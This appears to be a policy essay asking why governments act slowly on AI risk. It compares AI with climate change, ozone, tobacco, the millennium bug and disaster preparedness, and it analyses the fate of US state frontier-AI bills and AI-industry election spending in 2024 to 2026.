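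Matto Mildenberger's *Carbon Captured* (2020) explains why a change of government often fails to break this resistance. Polluting industries have what he calls "double representation": business groups defend their interests in right-wing parties, while trade unions in coal, steel and car-making do so in left-wing parties. These industries therefore have defenders in government whichever side wins.

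Many economists instead explain slow climate policy by free-riding, which is Olson's problem with countries in place of citizens. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the evidence for this is weak. If free-riding were the main problem, governments would wait for each other and do little without a treaty that punishes countries that cheat. But they have adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did and whether or not such a treaty existed. Norway introduced a carbon tax in 1991, a year before governments signed the first global climate treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger think conflict between winners and losers within each country explains the record at least as well.

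Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute an earlier account of what free-riding theory predicts. To illustrate free-riding, suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of emissions that one of them cuts saves every country $10 million. The first unit costs that country $1 million to cut, the second $2 million, and so on. A selfish country will cut 10 units, because the eleventh would cost $11 million and save it only $10 million. But each unit cut saves the world $100 million, so the country should cut 100.

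This country acts without a treaty and regardless of what the others do, just as Aklin and Mildenberger observed. It is still free-riding, because it does only a tenth of what would be best for everyone. Their evidence is therefore strong against the idea that free-riding stops governments from acting at all, but it does much less to explain why governments do too little.

The two explanations can also reinforce each other. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that the costs of climate policy fall heavily on fossil-fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. That pressure makes it harder for governments to cooperate.

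### Where AI differs

Researchers can check climate forecasts against measured temperatures, as Supran and colleagues did for Exxon's projections decades after they were made. Those who warn about loss of control of AI have no comparable record of tested forecasts. They also have no equivalent of the 97 per cent consensus figure, because AI experts disagree so widely. Climate policy stayed slow after the science was settled, so other obstacles can be enough to delay action. But uncertainty may still matter for AI, where much of it is real.

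AI is also changing much faster than the climate. Britain passed its Climate Change Act twenty years after governments set up the UN climate panel, and the law was still useful because the world had warmed by only a few tenths of a degree. A twenty-year delay on AI would be longer than the history of chatbots based on large language models. But speed could also strengthen politicians' incentives to act. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes long after the politicians who voted for it have retired, whereas an AI disaster could happen before the next election.

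Rules on frontier AI would require fewer changes from ordinary people than climate policy does. To cut emissions, billions of people have to heat their homes and travel differently, and they notice when petrol costs more. For this reason, Sterman thought climate policy could not succeed without public understanding. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI models, and a government could require them to test those models without asking voters to change their habits. Public misunderstanding should therefore matter less for AI, at least for modest rules. A small group of companies is also easier to inspect, but it can organise more easily too, as Olson's theory predicts. Public understanding would matter more for a ban on further development, because people who already rely on AI at work would feel its effects.

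National action may also achieve less on AI than on climate. Governments have been willing to act alone on climate, but if Yudkowsky is right that one country's AI ban would barely protect its citizens, this is weak evidence that they would act alone on AI.

Perhaps the most striking difference is that AI executives have warned legislators about the danger themselves, which oil companies did not do for decades. Exxon's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming while the company publicly cast doubt on climate science. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has published his fears about AI and asked for mandatory tests.

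Yet a company's public support for regulation can be tactical. Brulle describes Jacob Grumbach's research on companies in the US Climate Action Partnership, which supported a climate law. Some of them also belonged to a coal industry coalition that opposed one. Grumbach concluded that they preferred no law but wanted influence over the details in case one passed, and he noted that they stopped lobbying for a law once the threat of one had gone. AI companies that ask for regulation may well be sincere. A legislator can learn more by checking whether a company still supports regulation when a particular bill is close to passing, and what its trade associations are telling other legislators.

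## What ozone, tobacco, the millennium bug and disaster preparedness show

Climate science is hard to grasp and climate policy has rich opponents, so it is hard to tell from the slow progress on climate change which obstacle matters more. The four other risks in this table had different mixes of difficulty and opposition. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Risk | How hard was the argument? | How strong was organised opposition? | Years from credible warning to binding action |
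|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | Hard | Strong until 1986, then weaker | 4 to the American aerosol ban, 13 to the Montreal Protocol |
| Smoking | Easy | Very strong | 15 to warning labels, 59 to broad federal regulation |
| Millennium bug | Fairly hard | Weak | 5 |
| Natural disasters | Easy | Weak | No clear date, but New Orleans levee works that began after a 1965 hurricane were unfinished 40 years later |

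### Ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, and few voters could have checked the chemistry.

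Americans reacted quickly anyway. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that they cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. He thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up spray cans is no great hardship. In 1977, Congress let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to endanger health by affecting the ozone layer, without first proving harm. The next year, the EPA banned CFCs in all but essential aerosols.

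DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had fought such rules. One of its executives told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". The company also warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). But big brands such as Johnson Wax had already begun to abandon CFC sprays, so there was less business to lose by the time of the ban in 1978.

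Scientific uncertainty then slowed further action. In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. In 1982, some American negotiators said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known this in 1977. The Reagan administration's reluctance to impose new rules also contributed to the pause.

In 1985, British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, where ozone had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe note that the political stalemate ended while this dispute was intensifying, so governments did not wait for a complete explanation.

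In September 1986, DuPont called for worldwide limits on CFCs. It had previously argued that governments could safely wait because research would soon provide answers. It now expected the answers to take many more years and concluded that limits would be prudent in the meantime. It also said it could introduce substitutes in about five years if governments or the market provided an incentive.

Maxwell and Briscoe think profit was an important reason for that decision. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, and DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would not pay that much while ordinary CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. But the company's own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. Since DuPont had both scientific and commercial reasons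 for the decision, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

European governments had the same research, but most resisted controls. Britain was among the most reluctant, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British CFC producer, had considerable influence over the British government. By 1990, ICI had seen that it too could profit from substitutes, and European governments were pressing for a complete phase-out. Britain's change of position suggests that commercial interests mattered, although the evidence against CFCs had also grown stronger by then.

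Under the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half by 1998. The EPA had compared what the United States would gain from the treaty with what it would gain by making the same cuts alone, in 1985 dollars:

| | United States acts alone | Other countries join |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefit | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

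Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million additional American deaths by 2165 without controls. A forecast that far ahead is very uncertain, but even a tenth of the benefits the EPA estimated for the United States acting alone would have been more than six times the costs.

The United States therefore had no reason to cheat, because unlike a country in a prisoner's dilemma, it did better by cutting CFCs whatever others did. Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would pay much more than it gained from Kyoto, even if every country complied. The Senate approved the Montreal treaty unanimously and opposed the Kyoto approach by 95 votes to none. Britain, which had urged caution about acting on ozone, was among the keenest supporters of action on climate change.

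The formal calculation cannot explain everything that happened on ozone. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle an argument inside Reagan's administration in 1987, but by then DuPont had changed sides and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action. Sunstein replies, in effect, that many people had reached the same conclusion informally, which is plausible but hard to test.

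The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) objects that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. A few companies made CFCs, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Frontier AI is closer to ozone in this respect because it has few developers. But DuPont could replace one gas with another and keep its customers. If a government tells an AI company to stop building more powerful models, the company has no such replacement to sell. It could, however, keep selling its products under a law that required only testing.

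### Tobacco

The case against smoking was much easier to explain. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals with 649 similar patients who did not have it. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar findings in the United States that year.

The companies responded by making a simple message look complicated. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in 1953. Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, describes how they then created a scientific controversy by drawing academics into conflicts of interest. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry used methods similar to those of the 1950s to influence research on second-hand smoke from the 1970s.

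| Year | What happened in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1964 | The surgeon general, the government's chief public health doctor, reports that smoking causes lung cancer in men |
| 1965 | Congress requires a health warning on cigarette packets |
| 1970 | Congress bans cigarette advertising on radio and television |
| 1996 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claims the power to regulate tobacco |
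| 2000 | The Supreme Court rules, by five votes to four, that Congress never gave it that power |
| 2008 | The House votes to grant the power, but the Senate takes no vote |
| 2009 | Congress passes the law and President Obama signs it |

Manufactured doubt might explain much of the delay up to 1964. It explains the next 45 years less well, because the government had accepted the science by then, and by the late 1970s a large majority of Americans told pollsters that smoking caused lung cancer. Even the 1965 law gave the tobacco companies something they wanted by preventing states from requiring different warnings on packets.

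The final delay had little to do with understanding. The House passed the bill by 326 votes to 102 in July 2008 (Redhead and Burrows, 2008, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*), but President George W. Bush's administration opposed it. It became law less than a year later, with a new president and a more Democratic Congress, although nobody had discovered anything important about smoking in the meantime.

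By then, the largest cigarette company, Philip Morris, supported regulation. Its rivals complained that limits on advertising would help Philip Morris keep its lead. Like DuPont, it could expect to do better under the new rules than some of its competitors.

Regulation faced other obstacles besides the companies. About two-fifths of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, so strict rules would have annoyed many voters, and tobacco farming was important to several states. The figure of 59 years leaves out much earlier progress, including taxes, the advertising ban and local restrictions on smoking. But the 2009 law was the first to give a federal agency broad authority over the product itself. *Tobacco law a long-awaited victory for public health* (Krisberg, 2009) reports that the law came more than ten years after Congress first tried to grant that authority.

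### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might then calculate that a loan from 1999 had been running for minus 99 years. The fault was easy to describe, but it was hard to predict which systems would fail and whether one failure would cause others.

The American computer scientist Bob Bemer published a warning about the millennium bug in 1971, and hardly anyone acted on it. Interest grew after the consultant Peter de Jager wrote an article called *Doomsday 2000* in 1993. By then the deadline was close enough to affect the people in charge, though the problem was not much easier to explain than it had been in 1971. The delay before binding action was five years counting from de Jager's article, but 27 years counting from Bemer's warning.

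Companies had strong reasons to fix the millennium bug in their own systems. A bank that could not calculate interest would lose customers, and its directors might face lawsuits. It could not leave the work to other banks, because their repairs would not fix its programs. Computer consultants also earned money from the repairs, so the best-organised interest group favoured action.

In February 1998, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure the millennium bug did not disrupt important services. That October, American bank regulators issued enforceable standards, and Congress gave companies some legal protection when they shared information about the problem. The Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion in total. Most companies did not need a law to make them repair their computers, so the case is better evidence of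 organisations' ability to handle a technical warning than of legislatures' willingness to regulate.

When the date arrived, the failures were mostly minor. Critics pointed out that Italy and other countries that had started late also had little trouble, which suggests that the countries that acted sooner wasted some of their money. Others replied that the late starters depended less on old computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired.

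Engineers could also test a system for the millennium bug by setting its clock forward to 2000, but AI developers have no equally direct test for loss of control. No one knows when an AI catastrophe would happen, so a chief executive can hope that it would come after she has left.

### Disaster preparedness

Flood defences are easy to understand and few lobbyists oppose them. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the American government spent an average of about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

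*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) investigated whether voters encourage this. The study combined American county records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself over time, so permanent features, such as being on a coast, could not produce the result. It also removed the effects of changes across the whole country, such as a popular president.

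When the government raised disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending had no clear effect on votes. For Joan Tiller, deciding whether to support a safety law, the equivalent would be winning almost no votes from people who like the law.

To estimate what preparedness was worth, Healy and Malhotra measured how much damage fell after earlier spending. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by about 0.105 per cent, or $49.4 million:

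$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar

The benefits continue after those four years, though flood defences wear out and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Allowing for both, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness was worth about $15 in total. The margin of error on the damage estimate alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The next dollar might achieve less than the average one, because governments may choose the best projects first.

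Relief spending in the year before an election won about as much support as spending over the previous three years. Voters responded only to relief that individuals received directly, not to collective relief such as clearing debris. Short-sightedness alone does not explain these results. People may reward governments more readily for payments they receive than for preventing a flood from reaching their house.

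*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to give prevention priority over relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Prevention remained more popular than relief even after people had considered arguments for relief. The paper suggests that voters may fail to reward prevention because they do not hear about it. It also cites a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

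Both findings could be right. A voter may prefer prevention when a pollster asks her to choose, but not know which politician funded the new levee. Politicians would still have little incentive to build levees, but better-informed voters could change that. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that attributes opposition to a lack of information and misconceptions about the advantages of preparedness. Information may therefore matter even when the danger is simple, because voters also need to know what prevention achieves and who provided it.

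### If one of the ratings is wrong

On these ratings, the two harder arguments led to action sooner than the two easier ones, which is the opposite of what the complexity explanation predicts. Others might reasonably rate the cases differently. In the next table, action counts as quick if the first binding measure came within ten years. Disaster preparedness counts as slow because spending never caught up with the need.

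| Change to the ratings | Hard arguments with quick action | Easy arguments with quick action |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Ozone was easy, because people could picture skin cancer | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| The millennium bug was easy, because anyone can understand a wrong date | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Tobacco was hard, because voters could not judge the statistics | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
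| Disaster preparedness was hard, because its benefits are invisible | 2 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Ozone action was slow, because only the Montreal Protocol should count | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Reclassifying any one argument as easy or hard would not make the easy arguments lead to quick action more often than the hard ones, but reclassifying two can remove the pattern. If the ozone argument was easy and the tobacco argument was hard, then one of the two easy arguments and one of the two hard ones led to quick action.

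Organised opposition predicts slow government action less well than the history of tobacco might suggest. Ozone and tobacco both had strong opponents at first, but only ozone got quick action. Of the two causes with weak opponents, the millennium bug got quick action and disaster preparedness did not. The result changes if DuPont's change of position means that opposition on ozone should be rated weak. Two of the three weakly opposed causes then got quick action, and tobacco, the only strongly opposed one, did not. However, the quick action on ozone was the 1978 aerosol ban, which came while DuPont was still fighting regulation.

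A broader version of the incentive explanation fits all four cases. Consumers could easily give up aerosols, companies would have suffered from their own computer failures, tobacco companies stood to lose a great deal, and presidents won few votes by preparing for disasters. But incentives that explain a decision are easy to find once the outcome is known. In a stricter test, someone would rate the incentives before learning how quickly governments acted.

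Four cases are also very few. If two are hard and two easy, and two get quick action at random, they will be the two hard ones one time in six.

The choice of cases may also hide the effect of complexity, because a warning that nobody in government understood is unlikely to become a famous example. Suppose scientists give ten warnings that are hard to understand and ten that are easy, and governments act quickly on two of the hard ones and five of the easy ones. If historians remember a hard warning only when a government acted on it, they will count two successes out of two instead of two out of ten.

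## Whether industry opposition explains the fate of US state AI bills

State bills on frontier AI are a closer test than ozone or tobacco, because they concern AI risk directly and their history is on the public record. Companies or their allies fought several of these bills, but that alone does not show that the opposition decided their fate or that opponents were hiding their real reasons.

### California's veto

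State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training such a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

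The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that the technology industry campaigned intensely to defeat it. Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August, Wiener softened the bill in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges against developers. Anthropic, which had asked for some of the changes, said the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

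The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate passed it again by 30 to 9. Senate votes against it had risen from one to nine, even though the bill was now milder. Lobbying may explain the increase, or senators may have heard good objections over the summer that nobody had raised in May.

Some opponents described the bill wrongly. They warned that it would crush small start-ups, but it applied only to developers that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting someone else's, and hardly any start-up could spend that much. Other opponents understood the bill and disagreed with it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not believe that AI threatened humanity's survival. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle risks to national security. Developers of open models pointed out that they could not shut down copies that other people had downloaded,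 and Wiener then narrowed the shutdown requirement.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he rejected the bill as the remedy. He objected that it covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

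Many supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that a bill covering more models would have been even more likely to be vetoed, and notes that Newsom had warned only weeks earlier about a "chilling effect". He suspects that Newsom was worried about innovation, gave in to lobbying or was thinking of a run for president, but has no direct evidence for any of these. He also says Newsom may have misunderstood the danger. Rules about particular uses cannot contain a general-purpose model, because whoever has the model can put it to any use.

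Newsom had more to lose than most governors. He wrote in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That month, he had told a technology conference that he wanted regulation that supports "risk-taking, but not recklessness", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). He was not against AI laws in general. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he said he had approved 17 on generative AI in 30 days, mainly on deepfakes and digital likenesses.

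### What Newsom signed a year later

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report in June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener wrote much of this into a narrower bill, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

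| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
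| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training | $1 million |

SB 53 is the best available evidence about Newsom's reasons. He signed it even though it leaves out small, specialised models, as SB 1047 did. Wiener had dropped SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care, the parts companies had most reason to fear. This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to Newsom than the size threshold he complained about.

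A more charitable reading is that the experts' report had partly met his demand for evidence by 2025. A law that mostly requires companies to publish information also promises the public less, so it may create less of a false sense of security. But on both readings the obstacle was the choice of remedy, and neither implies that another briefing on catastrophic risk would have saved SB 1047.

### New York's bargain and Illinois's audits

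New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. New York's governors often bargain this way, because legislators who refuse the changes risk a veto.

The bill legislators passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than California's, and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

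Governor Hochul wanted to bring New York's AI law closer to California's, which meant weakening it. AI companies had complained about having to follow different rules in each state. Doing so does cost them money, though the complaint is also a convenient argument for them. President Trump had also signed an executive order against state AI regulation about a week before Hochul signed the bill. She could have acted for all of these reasons and still understood the danger.

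State legislators have since tried to stop one state's compromise from becoming the limit for all the others. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* describes a private group chat of nine Democrats from seven states. Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, founded it after noticing that lobbyists sometimes told different legislators different things. He and his co-sponsor considered one section, on independent audits, "weakened". They left it out of the Act and saved it for another bill, partly because other members of the group feared it would become the most any state could ask for.

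Illinois, one of the seven states, did require audits in its frontier AI law, SB 315. This was probably easier because developers already had to publish safety plans in California, so an audit mainly added a check on whether they followed them. It probably also helped that Illinois is home to few large AI developers, so its governor had less to fear from upsetting them than Newsom did. Party control cannot explain why only Illinois required audits, because Democrats ran New York too.

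In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set out a framework for independent AI audits. So opponents of SB 1047 delayed California's action on audits by two years but did not prevent it.

### Who stopped Utah's bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored HB 286 in Utah, a state that Republicans control. The bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, report safety incidents within 15 days and, for popular chatbots that children might use, publish a child protection plan. It would also have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026) describes the bill as narrow, with penalties of at most $1 million.

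| Date in 2026 | What happened to HB 286 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | A House committee recommends it by 8 votes to 0, with two members not voting |
| 5 February | The House "circles" it, setting it aside without a vote |
| 12 February | The White House sends its memo opposing the bill |
| 6 March | The House files it with the bills that did not pass |

The committee vote is from the Utah House of Representatives (2026), the date the bill was circled is from FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, and the final entry is from BillTrack50. The bill never reached the state Senate, although PYMNTS and Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) both report that it died there. They may have made this mistake because the White House addressed its letter to the Senate majority leader, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported.

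UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the memo came a few days before the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside. In the legislative record, Snider's motion came first, so the memo cannot have caused it. White House officials may still have influenced that decision, since they had spent weeks privately urging Fiefia to drop the bill, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. The memo may also have mattered afterward, because the House could have brought the bill back for a vote later in the session. Melissa McKay, who works for a child safety group in Utah, told Axios in *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) that the memo caused enough confusion to doom the bill.

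The body of the White House memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence that calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda, without giving reasons. Officials had also told Fiefia that no change would make the bill acceptable. If they had misread a clause or found a drafting error, they could have asked him to correct it. Their refusal suggests that they object to states making such rules at all.

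Michael McKell, the Senate sponsor of HB 286, said the White House had national security concerns but did not explain them, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Trump's December order had listed child safety as an exception to the federal preemption he wanted, and HB 286 was partly a child safety bill. The order also made some federal funding depend on states avoiding restrictive AI rules, so Utah's legislators risked losing that money as well as displeasing the president. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the administration's concerns and that lawmakers would keep studying the bill.

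Technical difficulty is a poor explanation for the fate of Utah's HB 286. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) reports that legislators advanced bills on deepfakes and on chatbots that simulate relationships in the same session. Those subjects are easier than frontier models, but eight committee members understood HB 286 well enough to support it. The known pressure came from the White House, which shared the industry's dislike of state rules, so industry opposition is not quite the right description either.

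After opposing the White House, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in June's Republican primary and won by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. The result doesn't show that voters rewarded him for HB 286, because they may have had other reasons for choosing him. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a press release for the bill, claims that 90 per cent of Utah voters supported it, but a bill's supporters rarely publish unfavourable polls. Even so, the primary gave other Republicans a reason to doubt that they would lose their seats for supporting such a bill.

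### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI rules in 2026. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from the business news outlet NDTV Profit, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

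| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million, and other AI safety supporters |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
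| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that the money does not go to elections. The spending totals are hard to compare. Public First supplied its own figure, and one tracker counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs in races for Congress. Part of the difference is spending on other races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's race for governor.

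The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him in the Democratic primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the RAISE Act without replacing him with an opponent of regulation.

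Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races, compared with 59 per cent for Public First's. But a network can get a high win rate by supporting people who were going to win anyway. Suppose it backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance and eight who each have a 40 per cent chance:

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.40 ≈ 41 winners

That matches Leading the Future's actual total, even though the example assumes its money changed nothing. A low win rate can also hide a real effect. If each of Public First's 17 candidates had started with a 45 per cent chance of winning, the expected number of winners would have been about eight, and ten won. To measure what the money achieved, researchers would need a good estimate of each candidate's chances before the networks spent anything.

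Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to Stan. Sledge found from federal records that, by late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes this as a "back the winners" strategy, which buys goodwill with future members of Congress as well as a flattering record of wins.

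Results were much worse where the outcome was in doubt. Leading the Future spent over $4 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost a seat her party normally holds easily. White counted twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election, and the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of them. Crypto companies supplied most of that money, so this is weak evidence about AI spending. Democrats also won all nine of those races, and a good year for Democrats would by itself explain the losses.

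Public First had mixed results too. It helped Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI Act, win a contested House seat. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 on the primary campaign of a Republican who lost the general election.

Election spending might still influence legislators it never targets, because they may drop a bill for fear of being targeted as Bores was. Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, told Axios that the group chat made her less intimidated by the prospect of heavy lobbying, which implies that the fear was real. But the threat did not always work. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

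Super PACs cannot explain the 2024 veto of SB 1047, because the super PAC Leading the Future did not start until August 2025. Newsom faced ordinary lobbying over the bill.

### How often the richer side wins

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues measured what ordinary lobbying achieves. They asked randomly chosen lobbyists in Washington which issue they had most recently worked on, then followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. Policy had not changed on about six in ten of them after four years. The side with more money won only slightly more than half the time. Having senior officials as allies was a better predictor of success.

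A bias towards existing policy can hide the influence of money or be mistaken for it. Suppose defenders of current law win 60 per cent of disputes regardless of spending, and the richer side defends current law in half of them. The richer side will win 60 per cent of the disputes in which it defends current law and 40 per cent of the others, or 50 per cent overall. In disputes over AI safety bills, the richer side usually defends current law, so companies would win most of them even if their spending had no effect. The same bias works against companies when they ask Congress to override state laws.

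Baumgartner and his colleagues did not conclude that money is harmless. Rich groups often appear on both sides of an issue, which cancels out some of their advantage, and current policy already reflects their past victories. The study also started from issues that lobbyists were working on, so it would have missed any proposals that nobody dared to make.

Most AI bills fail without anyone having to block them, and states enacted only about one in nine in 2025. SB 1047 and HB 286 need more explanation because both had passed stages at which many bills fail. Newsom signed more than four-fifths of the bills that reached him in 2024. California legislators could have overridden his veto of SB 1047 with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but that required 54 votes in the Assembly, where only 48 members had supported the bill.

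In both states, a senior official's opposition is a more direct explanation than how much companies spent. This fits the finding about official allies. But companies may have helped persuade Newsom, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, was a technology investor before he joined the government.

### When AI becomes a party issue

Legislators did not begin with fixed party positions on AI. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all supported managing AI carefully.

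The two parties disagreed about how to do it. Among Democrats, 67 per cent favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred a softer approach. Republicans also gave much more weight than Democrats to the views of private companies. Both parties were equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical and social effects.

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators contacted took part, and those who answer a survey about AI probably care about it more than their colleagues. With so few respondents, sampling error alone means the true gap on formal regulation could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. None of the respondents came from California, and the survey took place before ChatGPT was released. The survey shows that many legislators wanted AI rules early on, but not that they were worried about catastrophe.

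Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how people define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which older policy area they attach it to. Illinois is an example of how the kind of rule can matter. In 2019, its legislators agreed across party lines that employers should tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report the race of applicants whom AI had screened.

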